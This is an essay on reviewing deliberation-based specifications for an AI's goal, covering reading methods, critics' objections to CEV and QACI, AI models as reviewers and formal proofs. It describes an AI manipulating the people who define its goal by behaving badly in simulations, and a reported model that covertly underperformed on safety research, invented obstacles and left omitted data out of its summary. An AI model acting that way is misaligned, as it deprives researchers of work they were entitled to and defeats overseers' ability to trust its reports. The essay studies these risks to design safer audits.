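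In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the position of someone who will use the document and makes something from it. A reviewer reading as a tester writes a test for each requirement, checking whether there is enough information to write it and whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result. A reviewer reading as a designer drafts a design, and one reading as a user drafts a manual.

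Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, tried this with NASA software developers in 1994 and 1995. They planted faults in documents about a cash machine, a car park and spacecraft flight software. Each developer reviewed two documents in the usual way, learned one of the three perspectives, and then used it to review two others. The researchers combined the developers' results into imaginary teams of three and calculated the average share of the planted faults a team would have found.

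| Year and documents | Usual method | Three perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA | 79.3% | 85.3% |

Only the 1995 differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. That year the researchers had shortened the NASA documents, added training and moved the work to a classroom. Everyone used the new method second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Some experienced developers admitted going back to their usual habits. Years of experience in a role did not predict better results.

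Later research is less encouraging. Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments and found that teams using perspectives did better than teams with no set method but worse than teams with checklists. There were also strong signs that researchers' preferences had affected the results. When 30 graduate students read from the three perspectives, ten to each, the perspectives didn't differ significantly in the faults they covered, which weakens the main reason for combining them.

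The evidence is also mixed for a related method, in which each reader looks for one class of fault. Basili and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such readers did about 35% better than readers with a checklist or no method. An independent replication found no such advantage, but it confirmed that meeting to pool the faults did not raise the share of faults found, which is a reason to collect findings in writing.

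Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, compared two ways of giving readers a perspective. Some of their 43 graduate students followed step-by-step instructions, and others used a checklist focused on the perspective. The instructions made no detectable difference to how many faults the students found or how fast, and the students preferred the checklists.

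A convener could give each reviewer a short checklist for one viewpoint and, if there is time, a short written exercise. A reviewer reading as a participant might write a timetable for the first day of deliberation. Others could sketch the code, plan how a party would win under the voting rule, or list the ways an AI could raise its score. Nobody has tested these viewpoints on a deliberation specification.

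The experiments' results probably apply well to gaps, contradictions and ambiguous wording, but less well to biases, because the researchers could check the reviewers' answers against faults they had planted themselves. Even in the 1995 experiment, the average team using perspectives missed about 38% of the planted faults in the general documents.

### Whether the AI can influence the people who define its goal

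The three challenges below are direct evidence because critics aimed them at actual proposals or at rules such proposals might use, although none had an adjudicator.

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal, a participant worried that the AI could steer the modelled deliberators by "acausal control", meaning influence without physical contact. If the deliberators predict what the AI will do and respond to the prediction, the AI can choose its behaviour with their response in mind.

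In an invented example, the deliberators are choosing between a demanding definition of a good future and an easy one, and they simulate how the AI would act under each. An AI that expects this could behave badly in simulations that use the demanding definition and well in those that use the easy one. The deliberators might then choose the easy definition, which the AI can satisfy without doing much good. The participant came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of output the deliberators produce.

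Another participant answered that the deliberators should simply keep this AI out, as they must any other dangerous AI.

Christiano didn't think the deliberators could keep the AI out forever. He wrote that once they are powerful enough, they let the AI in, because this is how they control it. The number they give the AI to maximise has to depend on what the AI does, or the AI would have no reason to choose one action over another.

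One participant doubted that a fundamental line separates affecting the number, which the AI is supposed to do, from affecting the people who define it. The deliberators might want to work out how the AI would behave under several definitions before choosing one, and might deliberately cross the line once they knew how to do so safely.

The replies defend two different specifications. If the deliberators never model the AI, the seal is stronger, but they have to choose a definition without testing it. If they may model the AI, the seal depends on their judgment about when this is safe. The narrower objection that survives is that the specification has no rule for when the deliberators may start modelling the AI, and that this gap favours definitions that are easy to satisfy.

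A drafter could require the deliberators to settle the definition before they consider how this particular AI would behave. The deliberators then could not correct the definition after seeing how the AI exploits it. Nobody outside a sealed deliberation could enforce the rule, so it would work only if the deliberators wanted to follow it.

In the same discussion, one participant noted that the scheme would fail if the modelled person were a village fool, and asked how anyone could be sure that a reasonably intelligent person was clever enough. A defender said that the AI only has to reason about the likely conclusion, not run the whole deliberation. Another participant answered that this is true in principle but may not hold in practice, in which case the AI might use enormous resources on the calculation. The text does not limit the resources the AI may use.

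### Averaging over hypotheses or sampling one

The simplest version of QACI scores each of the AI's possible policies by taking a weighted average of the policy's scores under many hypotheses about the world. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation.

In a forum exchange with a reader, Leake explained why the AI should not trust only the most likely hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 40%, and under it policy X scores 1 and policy Y scores 0.9. Two others have weights of 30% each, and under both of them X scores 0 and Y scores 0.9. An AI that trusted only the most likely hypothesis would choose X, even though X scores 0 under hypotheses with 60% of the weight. The weighted average scores are 0.4 for X and 0.9 for Y, so an AI that used them would choose Y.

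The reader replied that averaging gives influence to corrupted hypotheses, in which something hostile has taken over the answer. Even if their combined weight is only 5%, which the reader considered conservative, they influence every decision. The reader suggested drawing one hypothesis at random, according to the weights, and following only that one.

Some numbers show how the opening works:

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
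|---|---|---|
| Sound hypotheses (95%) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted hypotheses (5%) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Weighted average | 0.95 | 50 |

Averaging selects Y, which scores 50 against 0.95 for X, even though the sound hypotheses give Y a score of zero. Any corrupted score above 19 would be enough for Y to win, since 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. Sampling follows a sound hypothesis 95% of the time, and in those cases it selects X.

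If no score can exceed 1, the corrupted hypotheses can add at most 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 to Y's average, compared with 0.95 for X. Averaging then selects X every time, while sampling still follows a corrupted hypothesis 5% of the time. The reader's repair would therefore make the bounded version worse in this example.

Leake and Persson's published mathematics already keeps scores between 0 and 1, but both sides of the exchange described scoring functions that could return any real number. The bound on scores settles this example, and a frozen text would have made its omission easier to notice.

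Bounding the scores doesn't remove all the influence of corrupted hypotheses. Suppose that the sound hypotheses give a policy Z a score of 0.96 and the corrupted ones give it 1. Its average is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.962, which beats the 0.95 for X. In general, corrupted hypotheses with a total weight of ε can overturn a preference of the sound ones if the gap between the two policies is smaller than

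ε / (1 − ε),

which is about 0.053 when ε is 5%.

A gap of 0.04 might be trivial or enormous, depending on how the person uses the scale. Someone who reserves 0 for endless torture and 1 for a wonderful future might give human extinction 0.96, because it is so much better than torture. The corrupted 5% could then bring about extinction. A drafter could respond to this new finding by asking the person to spread the scores over the outcomes the AI could realistically choose between, although people may disagree about which those are.

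If the AI sampled a new hypothesis for each decision, with a 5% chance each time of drawing a corrupted one, the chance of following a corrupted hypothesis at least once would pass 50% after 14 decisions (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%). The reader preferred to draw once and keep the result, although the whole future would then depend on that draw. The reader was not sure that sampling was safer, and proposed it as a question.

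The reader also found a flaw in the definition. QACI lets the person answer with a formula, and Leake had said that the formula could call the whole procedure again. If the person always answers a yes-or-no question with "the opposite of whatever this procedure returns", the procedure has no consistent answer. This resembles a result in logic that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define its own notion of truth. The drafter would have to restrict what formulas can refer to, perhaps through a hierarchy of languages in which each can describe only those below it. A reviewer can find this kind of flaw without knowing anything about the person who answers.

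### Majorities and minorities

Cederborg's objection to the fallback lottery was one of several. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he examines other rules for combining people's views. He assumes each time that the AI knows perfectly what everyone wants, so any fault he finds is in the rule, not in the prediction of people's wishes.

He begins with the Condorcet criterion from voting theory, which requires a rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. This option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion selects it, no matter how strongly the minority feels.

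In ordinary politics, such a majority would have to consider the consequences of persecution, which might include civil war, and people who barely care would drop the idea. Elections also choose officials whose powers are limited. A powerful AI could carry out the majority's wish without them having to sacrifice or risk anything. Cederborg concludes that a rule's good record in elections is weak evidence of how it would work inside an AI.

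A defender could reply that people would lose such wishes if they knew more and thought longer. This may well be true, but the voting rule doesn't guarantee it. The adjudicator decides whether the example is plausible enough to count. The objection also depends on which version is under review. CEV's 2004 rule gives weight to strong feelings and makes blocking easier, so a strongly opposed 49% would probably stop a majority that hardly cared.

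Measuring the strength of feelings can create a different fault. One method gives each person a utility function, rescales all the functions to have the same variance (how widely a person's scores spread around their average), and adds them up. Cederborg imagines a man, Bob, who gives the top score to exactly one option and the bottom score to all the others, while ordinary people rate many options as nearly ideal and many others as nearly the worst possible.

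Suppose, as a simplification, that there are N options, and Bob scores one of them 1 and the rest 0. His scores have a variance of (1/N)(1 − 1/N), so rescaling them to a variance of 1 widens the gap between his favourite and everything else to N/√(N − 1), or roughly √N. An ordinary person who scores half the options 1 and half 0 has a variance of ¼, so rescaling widens their gap to 2. Bob therefore counts as much as about √N / 2 ordinary people who all regard his favourite as the worst outcome.

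With 10,000 options, Bob can outvote almost 50 such people. To outvote eight billion, he needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. An AI that could redesign the world, or design its own successor, would have far more, so Bob would get what he wanted even if everyone else hated it. The method was meant to treat people equally, but it gives nearly all the power to the person with the narrowest wish.

Cederborg also follows a series of repairs. To protect minorities from a solid majority, a drafter can have people's representatives negotiate on the assumption that a random vote will settle any disagreement. The majority then has a reason to compromise, but this brings back the fallback lottery's fault of giving the most power to members who threaten the worst harm.

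The drafter could then limit the options to Pareto improvements, changes that make nobody worse off. But among billions of people, every possible action, including doing nothing, makes things worse for someone, so no options remain. If the drafter removes the random vote instead, the narrow majority regains complete control, the fault the repairs were meant to fix. A reviewer who checked each new version only against the latest finding could approve this last step, but would catch the problem by rechecking all the old findings.

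Cederborg argues that these rules share a deeper fault. An AI that does what a group wants will adopt preferences about each person in the group, and none of the rules gives that person meaningful influence over those preferences. He thinks a drafter could provide such influence, but only by giving up on an AI that follows the group as a whole.

Cederborg's examples make a good case for some protection of this kind, but they don't rule out a group rule that includes it. A drafter might combine a majority vote with a short list of things the AI may never do to anyone. Cederborg would probably answer that a clever AI could find ways around the list. Personal influence would also need a rule about which preferences concern which person. A plan to dam a river, for example, concerns everyone who lives beside it, and if each had a veto, there might again be no options left.

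### The kinds of fault that readers caught

The critics in these exchanges mostly found faults in rules about power, such as who may influence whom, how much weight a hypothesis gets, and whose wishes prevail when people disagree. They applied each rule to an extreme case and worked out the result by logic or simple arithmetic. Some faults were gaps, such as the missing rule about modelling the AI. Others came from numbers without a limit, a definition that refers to itself, or a voting rule that depended on safeguards outside the text.

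Critics can judge some clauses without knowing how the deliberators would think, but others are harder to judge this way. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests that a model of someone's moral thinking might need to include their surroundings, because its writer thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch. A reviewer can identify the clause about the environment and suggest how it might affect the deliberation, but can't say whether a couch would make the person more generous or more cautious after three centuries. The adjudicator shouldn't uphold a finding that doesn't specify the direction of the effect, but could keep it on file until a trial run shows it.

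## AI models as readers of the text

People can invent and work through extreme cases for only a few clauses, but each of a specification's 28 pairs of parts may need dozens of test cases. AI models can work through thousands. A convener can use the models to find unclear passages, draft findings for the adjudicator, and prove facts about the formal parts of the text.

### Disagreement as a sign of a gap

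If competent readers apply the same rule to the same case and reach different answers, the rule may not settle the case. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea to look for faults in model specifications, AI companies' documents on how their chatbots should behave.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, an AI model wrote a request that a chatbot could answer only by putting one value ahead of the other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. AI models also rewrote the requests to lean toward one value or the other, which produced more than 410,000 usable scenarios.

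Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then responded. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and a model then placed each response on the scale. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, taking the larger figure of the two values, and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six models score 5 and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

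One study tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in a text by checking responses from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (also one of the five) decided by majority vote whether each response complied. When five quite different responses all fail, the most likely explanation is that the specification allows no acceptable response.

| Scenarios sampled | All five responses comply | All five fail or are unclear |
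|---|---|---|
| At random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The share of scenarios in which all five OpenAI models failed rose with how far the models disagreed, from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. Reading some of these cases revealed contradictions between clauses. One clause requires the model to assume that users have good intentions, while others require it to withhold risky information, so any response to a request that might come from a researcher or a criminal breaks at least one of them.

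Disagreement is a good way to choose which cases people should read first, but it doesn't prove that a clause is faulty. Even where disagreement was high, at least one response passed in about 90% of cases. The judges were also unreliable. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses and OpenAI's o3 only 35.5%, and overall agreement among the three judges was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues checked these disputes and found that most came from different readings of the specification rather than carelessness. In one, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the judges differed on whether leaving out a true theory is inaccurate.

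Models can also agree where there is a fault, so a reviewer who looks only at disagreement can miss it. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification required them to present views from any part of the spectrum.

### Asking about cases instead of wording

A simpler method is to ask a model which passages are ambiguous. The evidence suggests that this works badly. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, wrote 20 possible university policies on free speech and collected 20 real campus disputes. For each policy, 30 Americans, balanced by political party, said whether it permitted the conduct in each dispute and whether it prohibited it. If x̄ is the average answer, with 1 for permitted and 0 for prohibited, the disagreement about a case is

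4x̄(1 − x̄),

which is 0 when everybody agrees and 1 when opinion is evenly divided. A policy's ambiguity is the average over all the cases. When AI models played the raters, their ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. When a model rated the wording directly, the correlation was much weaker. In a set of policies designed to sound decisive but divide people, or to sound vague but unite them, the direct ratings came out in nearly the reverse of the right order.

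*Illusion of Alignment* (2026) compares the same two approaches on conversations between people who wrongly think they agree. It scores each approach from 0 to 100%, rewarding the discovery of hidden disagreements and penalising false reports. GPT-5.4 scored 9.7% when it first picked out ambiguous phrases and 49.5% when it went straight to concrete questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored similarly with both approaches, at 39.9% and 43.0% respectively.

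For a deliberation specification, one question might be whether CEV's rule that everyone alive takes part includes someone who dies after the AI starts but before the extrapolation ends. If six of ten models answer yes and four answer no, the disagreement is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96, and the drafter should settle the point. If nine answer yes, the disagreement is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, and somebody should at least read the reasons given in the dissenting answer.

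The form of the question also affects the answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values, and the models did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Forcing them to choose would have hidden this. Reviewers should therefore allow the answer "the text leaves this open" and count it as half a yes. If all ten models give this answer, x̄ is 0.5 and the formula correctly reports the maximum, even though the models agree.

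Models may also favour whichever option comes first. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) deals with this by asking every question twice, with the options reversed the second time, and counting a model's choice only if it stays the same. Without such a check, reviewers could mistake the effect of option order for a gap in the text.

### What changes when the text governs a deliberation

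A chatbot's specification governs single replies, so a tester can see in seconds what a model does with it, but most of a deliberation specification governs a long process. A reviewer can ask a model whether a clause lets a participant bring in new colleagues, but the answer doesn't show what those colleagues would conclude. Reviewers can learn about that by having models play the deliberators in a trial run.

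Zhang's method also relied on models that their developers had already trained to follow a specification, so the disagreement partly reflected how that training went. No company has trained a model on a deliberation specification, so disagreement about one would come mainly from how models interpret the text, as it did in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025). They gave five freely available models 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution and asked whether chatbot responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. The models disagreed more than 85% of the time on two rules, one about equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit. A clause requiring an AI to follow what people would want "if they were closer to the people they wish they were" is at least as open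 to interpretation as these rules.

The most important difference is that disagreement among models reveals unclear clauses, whereas a reviewer of a deliberation looks mainly for clauses that tilt the result. CEV makes it easier to block a change than to bring one about, and ten models would probably all read that rule the same way, so their disagreement would not reveal it. Unclear clauses still matter to the review because they let someone tilt the result later. For example, if the text doesn't specify whether the dead take part, a programmer has to decide, and nobody will review that decision.

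Clarifying the text can move this freedom from the programmer to whoever writes the clarification. Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe such a process at Cisco, which needed consistent definitions of harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime, in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Models from different vendors label conversations, an AI traces each disagreement to a section of the definition and drafts an amendment, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. The harassment definition grew to more than 300 lines. The long definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 compared with one-paragraph definitions.

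This is a clear gain for a content filter, but in a deliberation specification each amendment could be a judgment call that helps one side. Suppose a model drafts 40 amendments and could have worded each in two acceptable ways. By Yudkowsky's measure, that is 40 bits of influence, and he was willing to tolerate about 1.6. A person who sees only one wording of each amendment can't undo much of that influence. The convener could require the model to supply both wordings and let the competing parties choose between them or toss a coin.

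He and colleagues tested another remedy, in which they left the rules unchanged and told the models how to interpret them. They borrowed 12 methods from American law, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, models disagreed the most or nearly the most when they had no guidance. Agreement improved under many of the methods for some rules, but under only a few for others. Instructions about interpretation also need review, because a broad reading of a rule such as "participants may add colleagues" gives existing participants more power.

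Drafters may resist clarification because they expect a vague text to win wider support. Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements were no better at winning support from both sides in four online public consultations, three in Austria and one in Taiwan. In a British experiment on group statements, the more ambiguous ones got fewer "strongly agree" answers, while the number of people who disagreed hardly changed. These findings are correlational, and consultation statements are much shorter than a specification, but the findings give drafters little reason to stay vague.

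### Findings that models propose

Models can also draft findings, naming the clause, the direction and the mechanism. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a useful format from data analysis. Before writing any code, the model quotes an ambiguous phrase from the instructions, explains how it could change the result, asks a question and offers two interpretations, and then the user decides. Graders sorted these reports into useful, partly useful and off-target, and found that quality depended on the model.

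False alarms can use up an adjudicator's time even when the model is fairly accurate, because most combinations of clauses are sound. In an invented example, a model checks 280 situations, ten for each pair of parts, and ten of the 280 contain a real fault. The model finds eight of these faults and wrongly flags 10% of the other 270 situations. The adjudicator then has 35 findings to review, 27 of them false alarms. At two days per finding, the review takes 70 working days.

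A second model can filter the list. *To Err Is Human* (2025) looks for mistakes in published AI research this way. One model reports objective errors, such as miscalculations and contradictions, and another rechecks each report and removes those it considers wrong. If a second model in the example removed 18 of the 27 false alarms and one real fault, the adjudicator would need 32 days to check the remaining 16 findings, seven of them real. Such a filter works best on claims that someone can check by rereading or recalculating. If the finding is that a reading list favours one side, the second model may just be giving another opinion.

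A filter also can't recover a fault that the first model missed, and adding more models helps only to a limited extent. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares how models and specialists read research on microbes and cancer. When asked for a study's limitations, the models tended to name the same ones as each other, while the specialists named different, complementary ones. GPT-5 found three mistakes in the presentation of results that a human evaluator had missed, but no model noticed two incorrectly drawn Venn diagrams that the evaluator had caught.

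A convener should therefore count distinct mechanisms, not the number of models that report them. If five models report that the stopping rule favours early majorities, the adjudicator has one finding to consider. Berlin and Swanda recommend using models from different vendors, because models from one family share biases and their agreement is weak evidence about the text. Using different vendors helps, but the models in the cancer study also came from more than one company, so the human reviewers should still read the clauses that every model passed.

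### Proving a property

A model can give an opinion on the formal parts of a specification, and it can also try to prove claims about them in Lean. Lean is a proof checker, a program that reads definitions, a theorem and a proof written in a precise language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. AI systems can now write very hard Lean proofs. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes the announcement of a Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Most properties of a voting rule should be far easier to prove.

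Equal treatment is a good candidate. Suppose n participants each supply a scoring function, u₁ to uₙ, and a combining rule F turns them into one result. The rule treats participants equally if, for every way π of reordering them,

F(u₍π(1)₎, …, u₍π(n)₎) = F(u₁, …, uₙ).

In other words, exchanging the names on the functions changes nothing. A plain average has this property because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A Lean proof would cover every possible group and set of views, while a reviewer trying examples can cover only some.

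A failed proof can be just as useful as a successful one. For example, an AI might try to prove that a rule treats change and the status quo equally when it adopts a change only if two-thirds of participants want it. If 60% want change, the status quo wins. If 60% want the status quo instead, it wins again, whereas a rule that treated the options equally would have reversed its verdict. The AI would find this counterexample quickly, and a reviewer could then report that the rule favors the status quo.

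Nobody appears to have proved such a property for an actual deliberation specification. QACI, the most formal proposal, is the most promising candidate.

A proof establishes only the property stated in its theorem. The variance rule that Cederborg criticised passes the test of equal treatment, because anyone with Bob's wishes would have Bob's power, but it still lets Bob outvote billions of people. A reviewer who saw that equal treatment had been proved might stop looking and miss this fault.

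The definitions also have to match what people meant. If a programmer defines the input to F as a list of valid scoring functions, the theorem holds for everyone whose answer is valid mathematics but leaves out the people who replied in ordinary prose. A theorem can also be true but not apply to the specification, for example if it assumes that every participant has unlimited time when the specification gives each of them a day.

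Having several models translate the text into formal language doesn't remove this risk. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming exercise whose instructions left open how to treat an empty word. Models translated the instructions many times into each of two formal languages. Most translations within each language agreed, but the most common version in one language conflicted with the most common version in the other. Someone using only one language would have seen strong agreement and no sign of a second plausible reading. A convener could likewise have models translate the text into two formal languages and send every conflict to the parties, who know what they meant to agree to.

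The people who approve a proof need to read its definitions and assumptions closely, but they can leave checking the steps to Lean. This makes proof unusually suitable for a model that nobody fully trusts, since Lean rejects an invalid step whatever the model's motives. A model that also writes the definitions could still mislead people.

### Whether the reviewer does its best

Findings and case readings have no such protection, because a model that finds a fault and omits it produces the same report as one that found nothing.

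OpenAI gave a reason to take this seriously in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). In August, staff using its GPT-6 Astra model for safety research had noticed that it was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher studying sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI tested the suspicion by changing only the names, comments and documentation in identical code, so that the same task looked like safety research in one version and work on AI capabilities in the other. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

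Outright refusals didn't explain the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them and 4.7 after OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points once OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. In one case, Astra left part of the requested data out of an export and decided not to mention this in its summary.

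OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, but couldn't rule out that Astra had motives that didn't appear in its written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz's post on the report, quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the model is uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to get around safeguards.

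The experiment used coding tasks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to reading a specification, but the cause might. Working out how 1% of participants could take control of a powerful AI's goal looks dangerous out of context, and a cautious model acting as the opponent might do it with less than full effort. Newer models don't clearly solve the problem. According to Mowshowitz's post on GPT-6.2, OpenAI found its latest models more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The newsletter Transformer reported that when OpenAI released Astra, it wrote that it would probably be unable to catch the model underperforming covertly.

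A convener can adapt OpenAI's test. Reviewers plant 30 faults in a copy of the text and prepare two versions, one presented as the goal of a future AI and the other as the rules of a citizens' assembly. If a model finds 20 faults in the assembly's rules but only 12 in the AI's goal, it is underperforming on the AI's goal. Finding 20 in both is some reason to trust its review, but only for faults like the planted ones. A model may also recognise the test and perform better because of it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated.

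A model that reviews its successors' goal may also have a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz warns that a misaligned AI could use its role in safety research to produce a misaligned successor. In a review, it would only have to leave certain faults unreported or suggest repairs that make the final goal easier to satisfy. Sealing the deliberation would not prevent this, because the model would influence the text before the deliberation starts.

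The conflict can arise unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. A model that favours efficiency may rate an early stopping rule as sensible and so not report it as a bias.

The convener should treat each model as an auditor with a stake in the outcome. The models should not all come from the developer that will build the final AI, and that developer's models should not write repairs. No model should adjudicate. The convener should keep every prompt and response, including those from runs that reported no faults, so that a later reviewer can check whether a model found a fault but left it out of its report.

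## Why some biases appear only when the deliberation is run

Even if the models do their best and careful people check every clause, they can still miss the bias in the invented example, where option A won 60% of runs with one report first and 45% with the other first. The specification only lists the two reports in an order, so reading it more closely won't reveal either percentage.

Four obstacles can keep reviewers from finding a bias by reading the specification. No general method can predict the outcome of every formally defined deliberation. Even for a single deliberation, predicting the outcome may take as much work as running it. The specification also refers to people without recording how they would react. Finally, the program built from the specification may not do what it describes. Reviewers need to know which obstacle they face, because a faster computer may help with a long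 calculation but can't supply missing facts about people.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that limits what anyone can learn from reading programs. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

A fully formal specification works like a program, so the theorem applies to it. A checker that could always determine whether a formal specification leads to conclusion A could also determine whether any program P finishes. We would give it a specification whose only instruction is for the deliberators to run P and conclude A if P finishes. That deliberation ends in A exactly when P finishes. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes, so nobody can build the checker.

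*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the program being checked contains a copy of the checker. In a deliberation, the participants could run the checker on their own specification and choose B whenever it predicted A. Christiano's modelled person could do this, given an unlimited computer and a copy of the reviewers' software.

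Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to make a very broad claim, that nobody can ensure the safety of a superintelligent AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge answered them in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers usually want to know about one program they wrote themselves. Likewise, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

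A reviewer is in the engineer's position, with one specification to examine. Rice's theorem doesn't stop the reviewer from proving, for example, that this deliberation always ends within a year. Fox (2024) goes further, arguing in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem can't in general settle whether people can decide if an arbitrary machine is moral or contained.

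Alfonseca and colleagues had already replied that a superintelligent AI might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answered that designers could build an AI that doesn't. It added that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but has reasons for choosing particular ones. Both points bear on the clause about tools. It is easier to prove things about deliberators limited to a short list of approved software than about deliberators who can run anything, though even those with an unlimited computer would probably not choose programs at random.

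The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about a specification's wording. A simple program can check whether every party has the same number of seats, because the answer doesn't depend on what the deliberators do.

When a specification allows its own replacement, as CEV does, a proof about the starting procedure may not cover the one that replaces it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that rewrite themselves. If rewriting can make a safe system unsafe, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide in every case whether the next rewrite will change a system's safety.

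Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can be permanently certified safe. This goes too far, because the proof assumes that some rewrites break the safety property. A drafter could require the deliberators to prove that a new procedure keeps the property before they adopt it, and Gumbau Mezquita's proof would then not apply. The deliberators would have to give up improvements that they couldn't prove safe, which might be a serious loss over several centuries.

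### Finite, but too long to work out

Rice's theorem does not apply to a deliberation that must finish on a fixed computer by a fixed date, because a reviewer could in principle check every possible case. Melo and colleagues point out that a network with an L-bit input has only 2^L possible inputs. But they suggest 2^80 steps as a practical limit, and 80 bits hold only ten typed characters. A reading list is longer than that, so checking every case would be impractical.

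Gumbau Mezquita illustrates this with chess. The rules fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but there are about 10^44 positions, far too many to examine. In the worst case, checking even one fixed, finite system can be this hard. Plenty of large systems behave simply, though, so a specification need not be a worst case.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, which likens Christiano's goal to counting the primes below 2^(2^100), mentions the hope that an AI could at least approximate an answer that people can't work out. This hope is justified for the primes, because a standard formula gives their number correctly to about 30 significant digits. But no known method could determine in a reasonable time whether that number is odd or even.

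A deliberation's verdict may be easy or hard to predict. If nearly every group of participants would ban torture, a rough forecast is enough to predict the verdict. If the verdict depends on which of two arguments the participants happened to hear in the second week, a forecast that gets almost everything right may still get the verdict wrong. A reader usually can't tell from the specification which kind of verdict a clause will produce.

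### Two simulated deliberations

Two computer simulations of reflective equilibrium, a method that many philosophers use for moral questions, illustrate this. In reflective equilibrium, a person starts with judgments about particular cases and a general principle, then adjusts each in light of the other until they fit. Deliberators who spend years thinking about values would probably do something similar. Each model is a complete formal specification that anyone can read, but the researchers still had to run it to learn how often its agents would agree.

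In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) write each case as a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance. For example, the rule (YYYY, 0.25) accepts YYYY and any case that differs from it in one of the four features. The agent sorts cases one at a time and has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can drop the intuition, change the tolerance, move the central case, or come back to the case later.

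Suppose two agents share the rule (YYYN, 0.25) and both meet NYYY, which their intuition tells them to accept. The rule rejects NYYY because it differs from the central case in two features. Both agents move the central case as little as possible, but two moves are equally small. One agent picks NYYN and the other picks YYYY. If the next case is YNYY, with no intuition attached, the first agent rejects it because it differs from NYYN in three features, while the second accepts it. Neither made a mistake, and both are now committed, because agents in the model can't reopen a case they have sorted.

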